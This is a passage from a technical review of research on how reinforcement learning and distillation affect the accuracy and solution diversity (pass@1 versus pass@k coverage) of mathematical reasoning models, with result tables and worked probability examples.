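Training sets usually pair each problem with one solution. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on several dissimilar solutions per problem would preserve more variety. They started with a public collection that has 16 long solutions to each problem. For 58% of the 1,600 problems that passed their quality filter, a language model judged that every solution followed essentially the same strategy.

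Their measure of dissimilarity compares solutions step by step. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. Each step of the shorter summary is then matched with the closest step of the longer one, and the score is the average distance between the matched pairs. A solution that only restates another in more detail scores low. The pair of solutions that the measure rated most dissimilar for a problem used different strategies 53% of the time, compared with 27% for a randomly chosen pair. Another language model judged whether the strategies differed, and it agreed with human labels in 78 of 100 cases.

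Ju and colleagues used the measure to choose 100 problems and three solutions to each. They compared this training set with one of the same size, made up of 300 randomly chosen problems with one solution each. The results for Qwen3-4B are below, with pass@1 followed by pass@16.

| Benchmark | Base model | One solution | Three random solutions | Three dissimilar solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 8.3%, 27.5% | 14.2%, 30.8% | 9.2%, 33.3% | 14.2%, 35.8% |
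| MATH500, hardest level | 46.1%, 75.0% | 49.3%, 77.4% | 49.1%, 77.2% | 52.6%, 79.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.5%, 66.0% | 42.4%, 66.6% | 40.1%, 67.4% | 41.9%, 68.1% |

They repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, three dissimilar solutions always gave a higher pass@16 than one solution, by one to five points. Pass@1 rose in six combinations, stayed level in one and fell by about half a point in two. Any single difference of this size is weak evidence (five points on AIME24 is one and a half problems), but chance is unlikely to explain a higher pass@16 in all nine.

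It is less clear that the extra solutions caused the improvement. On the hardest MATH500 problems, training on dissimilar solutions to random problems raised pass@16 by only 0.2 points over random solutions to random problems. Choosing problems with varied solutions, and then picking three of those solutions at random, raised it by 1.1 points. Choosing both the problems and the solutions for variety raised it by 2.1 points. Problems that allow several approaches may be better training material even with one solution each, which Ju and colleagues didn't test.

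Pass@16 peaked at three solutions per problem and fell slightly with four or five, because the fixed total of 300 examples then covered fewer problems. Training on all 16 unfiltered solutions to each of 225 problems, with the same number of updates, reached 77.8% on the hardest MATH500 problems, compared with 79.3% for the selected set.

The advantage remained after a further round of GRPO. On AIME24, the model that began with three solutions per problem reached a pass@1 of 17.5% and a pass@16 of 36.7%, compared with 15.8% and 32.5% for the model that began with one. It also scored higher on both measures in the other two benchmarks.

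### New versions of hard problems

Training data can also change during RLVR. Repeating a fixed set of problems lets a model earn rewards with solutions it has practically memorised. *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model write new versions of the problems it solves only some of the time.

The model sees one of its own correct solutions and writes a problem that the solution would answer. The new problem should have the same answer as the original, so no one has to work out a new answer. The model then tries to solve the new problem, and it earns a reward for writing the problem only if a moderate share of its attempts succeed. Otherwise, it could easily earn that reward by putting the answer in the question.

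Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 competition problems from a set called DAPO, and tested it on six hard benchmarks. They also tried simpler alternatives:

| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2% | 35.2% |
| Standard RLVR | 22.5% | 44.6% |
| Standard RLVR for longer | 24.6% | 46.3% |
| Extra rollouts on hard problems | 21.7% | 50.9% |
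| New versions of easier problems | 22.8% | 42.8% |
| New versions of hard problems | 27.9% | 53.1% |

Extra rollouts on hard problems produced about three quarters of the gain in pass@32, but they lowered pass@1 slightly, as pass@k training often does. New versions of the hard problems raised both metrics. The gains over standard RLVR were largest on AIME24 and AIME25. On AIME25, pass@1 was 40.5%, compared with 30.0% for standard RLVR, and pass@32 was 65.2%, compared with 42.4%. The gains on these two benchmarks, and so the averages, may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used scores on them to choose checkpoints.

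The method didn't help everywhere. On the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, pass@1 fell from 4.8% to 2.7% and pass@32 from 18.3% to 16.7%. Every answer in the DAPO set is a whole number, and the model seems to have adapted to that. On MATH-500, which includes other kinds of answers, accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 87.0% after standard RLVR. Adding 8,000 problems with such answers to the training data raised it to 88.6%.

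Liang and colleagues also measured pass@k up to 1,024 attempts. On MATH-500, where lucky guesses are less of a problem than on AIME, the starting model overtook the standard RLVR model at large k, but not the model trained on new versions.

### What a stronger model's solutions add

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RLVR, raised pass@k even at large k. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) asked whether the gain came from the teacher's way of reasoning or from knowledge the base model lacked.

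They sampled 256 attempts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and dropped the problems it never solved. They then fine-tuned it on up to four correct solutions to each remaining problem, written by the stronger model QwQ-32B. They argue that the model could learn only new reasoning habits from these solutions, since it could already solve all the problems. They compared this "reasoning-only" model with DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base model, which was trained on 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1.

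The reasoning-only model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but at large k its pass@k was no better than the base model's. DeepSeek's version gained on both measures. On AIME25 its pass@256 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, a difference of four problems.

Like RLVR models, the reasoning-only model failed to solve some hard problems that the base model could solve. The base model solved 18 MATH500 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. Of these 18, the reasoning-only model never solved seven, an RLVR-trained version never solved three, and DeepSeek's version never solved two. Some of these losses are due to chance, since a model with a 1/256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time.

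Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises coverage only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of new knowledge, because DeepSeek's version also had a different teacher and at least 27 times as many solutions. Scale could therefore account for some of the difference. A cleaner test would keep QwQ-32B as the teacher and restore the dropped problems. The results still show that a strong teacher isn't enough to raise coverage if its solutions are only for problems the model can already solve.

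In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 attempts per problem from base, distilled and RL-trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They grouped attempts with similar text and counted each group as one distinct solution. RL sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions and usually reduced the number of distinct correct ones too. Distillation increased the number of distinct correct solutions but left many wrong ones. RL after distillation removed wrong solutions, which may be why training in that order works well.

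The RL result is more convincing than the distillation result. A model that succeeds more often has more correct attempts to group, so distillation could raise the number of distinct correct solutions just by raising accuracy. RL lowered that number even though accuracy rose, except in Llama-3.1-8B, which had more distinct correct solutions after RL. The grouping relies on overlapping strings of characters, so it measures differences in wording as well as in method.

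### Why fine-tuning narrows some models and widens others

Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced coverage, while the distilled DeepSeek models gained it. One reason is how much the models could learn from the solutions. Dang and colleagues trained Gemma for ten passes on rephrased versions of familiar kinds of problems. When they instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on 114,000 mathematics, science and programming questions with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, pass@k on AIME24 eventually improved more slowly but didn't fall. Qwen's answers still became less varied, so new abilities seem to have outweighed the narrowing. Its larger size may also have helped.

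A second experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the point about content. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct solutions to the training problems. This raised its accuracy on new problems only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning the same model on solutions from its RLVR-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RLVR-trained version's 74.8%.

The length of training matters too. Gemma's pass@k rose before it fell, so a shorter run would have improved both measures. Ju and colleagues made about 225 small updates in each of their main runs with Qwen3-4B, which may have been too few for a decline to begin. Their gains in pass@16 therefore don't show that varied solutions would prevent a decline in much longer training.

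Fine-tuning can increase the number of distinct correct solutions even with only one teacher solution per problem, as Matsutani and colleagues found with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Variety seems to matter more in long runs, where *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* found that several methods per problem kept coverage nearly stable.

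## How does the sensitivity of the final answer to the reasoning shape the trade-off?

Varied reasoning can raise coverage only if it changes whether the final answer is right. If a model reaches the same answer whichever approach it takes, varying the approach changes neither pass@k nor pass@1. If different problems need different approaches, trying several raises pass@k, and it lowers pass@1 only when the added approaches are less accurate on average. The experiments so far fit this explanation fairly well, but none tests it directly.

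### A fork with two branches

Suppose every solution begins with a choice between two branches, A and B. On half the problems, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. On the other half, these probabilities are reversed. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem.

If the model always takes branch A, pass@1 is 0.50 and pass@8 is about 0.92. If it picks a branch at random for each attempt, its success probability is 0.5 on every problem, so pass@1 stays at 0.50 and pass@8 rises to about 0.996.

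The benefit depends on how well B works on each half. The last two columns give pass@1, then pass@8.

| Case | Success after A on each half | Success after B on each half | Always A | A or B at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B suits the other half | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.500, 0.916 | 0.500, 0.996 |
| The branch doesn't matter | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.500, 0.916 | 0.500, 0.916 |
| B is worse on average | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.500, 0.916 | 0.425, 0.987 |

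Let d be the change in a problem's success probability when the model takes B instead of A. If a model that always takes A switches to B in a small share s of its attempts, then

- change in pass@1 = s × average of d
- change in pass@k ≈ s × average of k(1 − p)^(k−1) d

The second line has the same weight as pass@k training. For k = 8, the weight is about 1.7 where p is 0.2 and almost zero where p is 0.8, so only the effect on the hard half matters. In the last case in the table, each percentage point of attempts moved to B lowers pass@1 by 0.15 points and at first raises pass@8 by about 0.34 points. If d is zero on every problem, neither measure changes.

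The trade-off in this example arises because the model cannot distinguish which branch suits each problem. A model that could would have a pass@1 of 0.80 and a pass@8 of practically 1. The example is only an illustration, and real solutions contain many choices with unknown effects.

### Where training removes alternatives

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in a solution where RLVR removes alternatives. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution, and they grouped these by opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×".

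They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also examined a public GRPO run that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last column below shows the average share of a problem's valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts. This share differs from coverage, which counts solved problems.

| Run and training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
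| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Both runs lost coverage as well as variety. The comparison starts after some training because the untrained model rarely followed the required answer format. In the PPO experiment, the untrained model's pass@256 was 22.8%, so the final model still covered more problems than it did before training.

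Zhou and Li then measured the probability each model assigned to a fixed set of valid solutions early and late in training. In the PPO run, tokens up to the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, and later tokens only about 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the factors were about 3,200 and 2. Training had mostly stopped the models from starting these solutions but had much less effect on the probability of the later tokens.

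The PPO model could still complete solutions from openings it had stopped using. Zhou and Li identified 28 openings that it had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied one of these openings, the step-275 model completed a valid solution that way 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model.

The missing openings explain only part of the lost coverage. Between steps 50 and 275, the PPO model lost 33 problems that it still couldn't solve in 2,048 attempts. Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into failed attempts at 32 of them, and the model then completed a solution with that opening 17.6% of the time. But an empty insertion at the same point also led to a valid solution of any kind 11.7% of the time, so interrupting a failed attempt helped even without a suggested opening.

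Rare openings are hard to make common again because of the same sampling feedback that favours algebra over geometry in the earlier example. In Zhou and Li's simplified calculation, the average training update to an opening is proportional to how often the model uses it, multiplied by its success rate minus that of the average opening.

In the two-branch example, updates on half of the problems push the model towards A, and updates on the other half push it equally strongly towards B. If the model can't distinguish the two halves, these updates cancel, so they don't move a model that has settled on A back towards B.

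Zhou and Li also tried to restore the lost openings by blending the late PPO model's weights in layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50. In 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the share of valid solutions found rose from 11.1% to 15.2%. Pass@1 rose from 27.8% to 30.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raising the temperature to 1.0 instead increased the share of valid solutions found only to 12.7% and lowered pass@1 to 26.4%. Finding more distinct solutions doesn't necessarily mean solving more problems.

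RL can make the first steps of a model's solutions less varied without lowering coverage. On six mathematics benchmarks, RL reduced the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's first calculation by 30%, but pass@64 barely changed, going from 75.4% to 76.0%. On one GSM8K problem about baking cookies, the base model sometimes worked backwards from the final number, while the RL-trained model never did in 64 attempts. Both models solved the problem, so losing that approach didn't reduce coverage.

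### Forks in the training data

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* defines a fork as a point where several continuations are workable but the text so far doesn't show how to choose between them. Training solutions usually show the successful choice without the reason for it.

The paper tests this with chains of equations that branch from a starting value, where only one branch leads to the variable in the question. Solving forwards requires picking a branch at the first step, while solving backwards from the question avoids that choice. Models fine-tuned on backward solutions reached near-perfect pass@k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. These models also became highly confident in their choice of branch, even when it was wrong.

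Training on forward solutions that included a short reason for choosing each branch also prevented coverage from collapsing, which suggests that backward solutions don't help only because working backwards is easier. RLVR produced the same contrast between forward and backward solutions, so the effect isn't specific to imitation.

A second experiment used GSM8K solutions, with the same even split between words and code in both training conditions. When each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, models gradually developed a strong preference for words or code on each test problem. The preferences stayed more balanced when every training problem appeared with both kinds, which fits the paper's finding that several methods per problem preserve coverage.

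Zhou and Li found a similar effect in Countdown when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on valid solutions. The model found 47.1% of the valid solutions to new problems when trained on one solution per problem, and 76.6% when trained on eight.

### Can the first word be a fork?

A seemingly empty opening word can change the rest of a solution. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* found that when models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started with "Okay" or "Alright", they wrote longer solutions with more checking and were more accurate on mathematics benchmarks. On simple questions about capital cities, however, the models did better when they started with "To", which led to shorter reasoning.

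The same paper used this to recover coverage without retraining. It fine-tuned two small models and made each attempt at a GSM8K problem begin with one of the eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random. Late in fine-tuning, this gave a much higher pass@k than ordinary sampling. It also did better than raising the temperature, especially for 8 to 32 attempts. The models could therefore still produce at least some of the solutions that ordinary sampling no longer found.

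Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, vary the first token of solutions during training. They first measured how much this token affects accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned an average probability of 65% to its most likely first token and about 0.001% to its twentieth. Yet accuracy was 87.7% when solutions began with the most likely token and 85.4% when they began with the twentieth. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy gap was at most 6.3 percentage points.

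The effect of the first token on accuracy varies between models. In the base version of Gemma4-31B, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most likely first token to 55.3% with the twentieth most likely. In the instruction-tuned version, it stayed at about 96.6%.

The REFT method randomly picks four of the twenty most likely first tokens for each training problem and divides the rollouts equally among them. Everything after the first token works as usual. Each cell below gives pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64.

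| Model and test | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with REFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 80.1%, 94.2%, 98.2% | 84.5%, 95.4%, 98.6% | 86.3%, 96.1%, 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 51.4%, 78.0%, 87.8% | 59.8%, 79.4%, 88.2% | 61.0%, 81.2%, 89.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 29.8%, 64.0%, 80.6% | 35.6%, 64.8%, 81.8% | 36.8%, 65.4%, 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.4%, 80.0%, 89.2% | 72.0%, 86.4%, 90.8% | 73.6%, 87.2%, 92.0% |

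REFT improved pass@1 without lowering pass@k in all four comparisons, though the gains on MATH-500 were at most two points. Kim and No report average pass@1 gains of three to five points over three training runs, but those averages give the small AIME and AMC sets as much weight as MATH-500. GRPO itself raised pass@64 above the starting model's, so this experiment doesn't test whether REFT prevents a decline at larger k.

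Accuracy might be nearly equal across first tokens because each problem is equally easy whichever token comes first, or because some problems favour one token and others another, and the differences cancel in the average. In the two-branch example, A and B also have the same average accuracy, although the choice between them matters on every problem. Average accuracy can therefore show that exploring other first tokens barely lowers average accuracy, but not whether it should raise coverage. Determining that would require the success rate after each first token on each problem.

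Kim and No also tried varying a later token. In a GSM8K test with Qwen2.5-3B, they applied the same procedure to the position with the highest entropy among the first 64 tokens. Pass@1 was 85.4% and pass@64 was 98.0%, compared with 86.3% and 99.4% for REFT. The pass@64 difference is about 19 of 1,319 problems. So a position where the model is uncertain about the next token isn't necessarily a useful place to explore.

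### Borrowing a few later choices

Most of the gain from RL can come from a small fraction of the tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside its GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems. At each step, they used the trained model's most likely next token if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise sampled from the base model.

This hybrid used the trained model's choice at about 4% of positions. Its pass@1 was 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained model, so it recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised pass@1 to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points.

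Which later choices were useful depended on context. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting that word into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, most replacements were ordinary changes of wording rather than obvious signs of reflection.

Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that inserting a small fraction of the RL model's tokens into the base model's solutions recovered the gain from RL, and that inserting a few of the base model's tokens into the RL model's solutions removed it. It also found that the RL model's preferred tokens at these points were usually already plausible under the base model.

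Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the gain could coexist with coverage, using 256 or more attempts per problem:

| Starting model | Measure | Base model | RL-trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | pass@256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | pass@1 | 19.8% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | pass@256 | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

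The 4-billion-parameter hybrid kept nearly all of the pass@1 gain and had higher coverage than either model alone. Its coverage lead was statistically significant over the trained model but fell just short of significance over the base model. Using the trained model for 92% of whole attempts and the base model for the rest gave about the same pass@1 as the hybrid but a pass@256 of only 61.5%. Combining the models within a solution therefore gave better coverage than choosing one model for each attempt.

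All the hybrid's solutions in the main 16-attempt test started with "Alright", so high coverage doesn't require variety in the first word. But the wording soon varied. On average, the hybrid's 16 attempts at a problem had 9.7 different versions of the first 300 characters, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model.

The coverage results come from AIME, where varied guesses can occasionally be right by chance. On MATH-500, the hybrid and the trained model had almost the same pass@16, at 94.5% and 94.7%. The hybrid shows that it is possible to keep most of a pass@1 gain while losing less variety than the trained model does. But it needs both models at every step, and Zhang and colleagues haven't turned it into a way to train a single model.

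### When does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Many steps in a solution have little effect on whether its final answer is correct. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures this by cutting a solution at successive line breaks and completing it 16 times from each point. In one AIME solution with 128 line breaks, the estimated chance of success changed by at least 25 points at only eight of them. Some of those changes could be noise, since 16 completions give a rough estimate.

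The paper's training method looks for such points with less computation. It pauses a solution at up to 16 line breaks, adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and reads the probabilities of the next token. It then generates an alternative continuation from just before the step where those probabilities change most. In the AIME example, six of the ten points chosen by token-level entropy were where the answer was already settled. So uncertainty about wording is a poor guide to uncertainty about the outcome, which may help explain why Wu and colleagues found token-level and answer-level entropy moving in opposite directions.

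Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how the answer's dependence on the reasoning varies with difficulty. They took solutions that had reached the right answer, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

The benchmarks were GSM8K, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the model's ordinary accuracy, then the share of altered solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

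| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, an altered step did more harm on the harder tests. The kinds of alteration differed between tests, but the contrast for Gemma was even larger when only number changes were compared, rising from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on a hard arithmetic task. Human checks suggest that the paper overstates the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, people attributed 24% of outcomes to followed errors, compared with the paper's 44%. Their figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the tests ranked in the same order as in the paper.

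Changing an early step also mattered more than changing a late one. Gemma's solutions ended in a wrong answer 33.5% of the time when Jia and Mu changed a step a quarter of the way through, and 22.5% of the time when the changed step was three quarters of the way through. Part of this difference arises because more steps follow an early error, and those steps can also go wrong.

These findings fit the fork explanation. On easy problems, the model often reaches the right answer regardless of what its written steps contain, so losing alternative reasoning does little harm. The reasoning matters more on hard problems, where pass@k at large k has the most room to change.

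However, the experiment shows only that a bad step can ruin a correct solution. It does not test whether a different step can turn a failed solution into a correct one, which is how coverage rises. Jia and Mu also used only problems that the model had solved, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems it almost never solves. If answers on hard problems are more sensitive to mistakes, unsuccessful exploration on those problems will also reduce pass@1 more.

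The distilled DeepSeek model was much less sensitive to altered steps. Jia and Mu attribute this to reasoning-specific RL, although the model learned by imitating solutions from an RL-trained model. A model that can repair its mistakes loses less pass@1 when it tries a poor branch, but it may also gain less coverage from trying different branches because more of them end at the same answer.

No training study appears to have measured pass@1 and pass@k together with the sensitivity of final answers to the reasoning. Kim and No come closest, but they measure average accuracy after different first tokens, not how each problem's success rate depends on the first token. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* uses changes in the predicted answer to guide training, but reports its gains as accuracy, including an average improvement of 2.6 points in mathematics over the strongest alternative for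 OLMo-3-7B.

One could test the fork explanation directly by adding the same amount of variety at sensitive points in one training run and at insensitive points in another. If the explanation is right, only variety at sensitive points should raise pass@k, and pass@1 should fall only when the added branches are worse on average.

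## Must every gain in pass@1 cost some coverage?

A gain in pass@1 does not have to reduce coverage unless a model's ways of solving problems compete for the same probability and none can substitute for another. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest case that a loss is unavoidable. It proves that, under certain conditions, every RLVR update that raises pass@1 makes the model worse at some problem, and that, under a further condition, the base model overtakes the trained one at large k. The main proofs hold, but the conditions exclude several things that real models can do.

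### A model with shared strategies

Liu treats a language model as a mix of strategies. Strategy j gets a share wⱼ of the attempts, the shares add up to one, and the mix is the same for every problem. Let qₓⱼ be the probability that strategy j solves problem x. These numbers form a matrix with one row per problem and one column per strategy. The success probability on problem x is then

pₓ = Σⱼ wⱼ qₓⱼ.

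If fⱼ is the average success rate of strategy j over all problems, pass@1 is Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ.

Training changes only the shares. Liu represents RLVR as an exponential tilt, in which each strategy's new share is proportional to

old share × e^(τ fⱼ),

where τ grows as training continues. Strategies that do well on average gain share at the expense of the others. The formula is exact for an idealised form of RL, and in Liu's simulations GRPO stayed very close to it.

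The tilt keeps the starting ratio between two strategies with the same average success, unlike the sampling feedback that favoured algebra over geometry. Any narrowing therefore comes from real differences in average success.

### Why some problem has to lose

Liu's main condition is exclusive specialisation, which means that each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems. The proof is short:

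1. The shares add up to one, so if one strategy gains share, another loses it.
2. Take a problem that only the losing strategy j can solve. Its success probability is wⱼ qₓⱼ.
3. Training leaves qₓⱼ unchanged and lowers wⱼ, so the success probability falls. Pass@k on that problem falls with it, for every k.

These steps don't depend on the reward. Any change to the mix makes some problem harder, even a change that lowers pass@1 or returns a trained model to its starting point.

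Real strategies seldom have a success rate of exactly zero on each other's problems, so Liu also proves a version that allows small nonzero rates. Suppose each of M strategies solves some problems with probability at least d, while every other strategy solves those problems with probability at most ε. Some problem must still lose coverage if (M − 1)ε is less than d/2. For example, with four strategies and d = 0.6, the condition holds when ε is below 0.1.

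Suppose every problem can be given a positive weight so that all the strategies have the same weighted total of successes. Then every mix of those strategies has that total too, so success can't rise on one problem without falling on another. Liu proves the converse with Stiemke's lemma, a result about linear inequalities. If no such weights exist, some change to the mix helps at least one problem and hurts none.

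### From one lost problem to a crossover

A loss on one problem needn't lower average pass@k. Suppose strategy A solves 70% of problems, each with probability 0.8, and strategy B solves the other 30%, also with probability 0.8. Neither ever solves the other's problems. The average success rates are 0.56 for A and 0.24 for B, so training moves the model towards A. If A starts with 60% of the attempts, training has these effects:

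| Share of A | Success on A's problems | Success on B's problems | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 43.2% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 49.6% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.04 | 54.4% | 78.4% | 97.8% |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.008 | 55.7% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

Pass@1 rises and pass@8 falls because B's problems were already the harder ones. When k is large, pass@k depends mainly on the hardest problems, so a model that gets worse at those eventually scores lower.

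Liu's second condition, fine coverage, guarantees this outcome. It requires every strategy that can solve the hardest problems to have an average success rate below the starting model's pass@1. In the example, B's success rate of 0.24 is below the starting pass@1 of 0.432. All such strategies then lose share, and a crossover must occur at some k. The theorem sets no upper limit on that k, so it could be far beyond any practical number of attempts.

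If the model instead starts with A at only 30%, its success rate is 0.24 on A's problems and 0.56 on B's, so A's problems are harder. Training that raises A's share to 50% brings the success rate on every problem to 0.40. B's problems have become harder, as the first theorem requires, but pass@k has risen for every k, with pass@1 going from 33.6% to 40.0% and pass@8 from 92.2% to 98.3%.

A crossover can still appear later. When A reaches 90%, the success rate on B's problems has fallen to 0.08, and the starting model is ahead from k = 5 onwards. Fine coverage is therefore sufficient for a crossover but not necessary. In one set of Liu's simulations without fine coverage, training made at least one problem harder in 96% of cases and produced a crossover in 15%.

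The second starting point is also a counterexample to a stronger claim in Liu's paper, that removing the crossover entirely means giving up the entire gain in pass@1. Pass@k is an average across problems, so gains on hard problems can outweigh losses on easier ones. The claim would be true if avoiding a crossover required protecting every problem.

### How many times can the curves cross?

Pass@k plots usually show one crossover. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives two conditions under which there can't be more. A problem's success probability after training must depend only on its probability before, and there must be a single break-even point p*, below which problems get harder and above which they get easier. (Liu cites an earlier version, *RLVR is a Kernel, Not a Function*, by Yang and Chen.)

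All the gains then come from problems above p*, where the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks at least as fast as (1 − p*)^k. The losses come only from problems below p*, where that chance shrinks more slowly. So once the losses outweigh the gains at some k, they also outweigh them at every larger k.

Liu and Yang each prove a more general bound. For each value of p, they consider the share of problems with a success probability of at most p, and subtract the base model's share from the trained model's. The curves can cross no more often than this difference changes sign as p goes from 0 to 1. If training moves problems towards both extremes, the difference is positive at low p and negative at high p, so the curves cross at most once. Liu also constructs artificial cases with up to six crossovers.

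Preserving the order of problems by difficulty during training does not guarantee a single crossover, contrary to Liu's claim. Suppose training lowers the success probability from 0.9 to 0.6 on half the problems, raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 on 30%, and lowers it from 0.001 to 0.0001 on the remaining 20%. The order is unchanged, but pass@1 falls from 48.0% to 39.0%, pass@8 rises from 67.2% to 78.3%, and pass@1000 falls from 92.6% to 81.9%, so the curves cross twice. Yang's requirement of a single break-even point rules out this case.

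Real training doesn't meet Yang's first condition either. In all 20 datasets that Yang examined, problems of equal starting difficulty had different outcomes. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME24 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 and the other in none. Yang split the attempts into halves and found the same contrast in both, so it isn't sampling noise. A second crossover is therefore possible in principle, and only the general bound applies.

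### When a gain costs nothing

Exclusive specialisation is a demanding condition. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best one on some problem, as a three-strategy example of Liu's shows:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A model that uses the three strategies equally often has success rates of 95.3%, 95.3% and 66.7% on the three problems. If it switches entirely to strategy 3, the rates rise to 96%, 96% and 100%. Every rate improves, even though strategies 1 and 2 were each the best on one problem, because strategy 3 is a good enough substitute for both.

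Pass@1 can also rise without reducing coverage when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Models plausibly learn some strategies of this kind from RLVR, such as finishing an answer within the length limit.

Liu's use of one mix for all problems is a more serious restriction. Liu also considers the opposite extreme, a model with a separate policy for each problem, trained on exact gradients. No success probability ever falls in that case, so coverage can fall only if problems share something, as in prompt interference. Real models lie between these extremes because they use the same weights for every problem but read the problem before choosing a method.

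As in the earlier example of a fork with two branches, a model that could recognise which strategy suits each problem would avoid the trade-off. Its pass@1 would rise from 43.2% to 80%, without a lower success rate on any problem. Exclusive specialisation would still hold, but the model would no longer have to use the same mix of strategies on every problem. Liu's theorem therefore applies only among problems that the model treats alike, and a model can improve both pass@1 and coverage by learning to tell problems apart.

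### Can training change the strategies themselves?

Liu's model also fixes the matrix of success rates, so training can't make a strategy work better or add a new one. Suppose instead that, in the same example, training raises A's share from 60% to 65% and the success rate of both strategies from 0.8 to 0.92. Success on B's problems then stays at 0.32, and pass@1 rises to 51.5%.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested whether RL can go beyond what the starting model already does. Qwen3-1.7B initially showed one behaviour about 0.5% of the time. It failed to learn this behaviour with a right-or-wrong reward, but reached nearly 50% with partial credit for intermediate progress. The behaviour was rare rather than new, since 256 attempts at the starting rate would find it 72% of the time. But in a related experiment, the model also combined partial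 steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference ones, which is closer to a new strategy.

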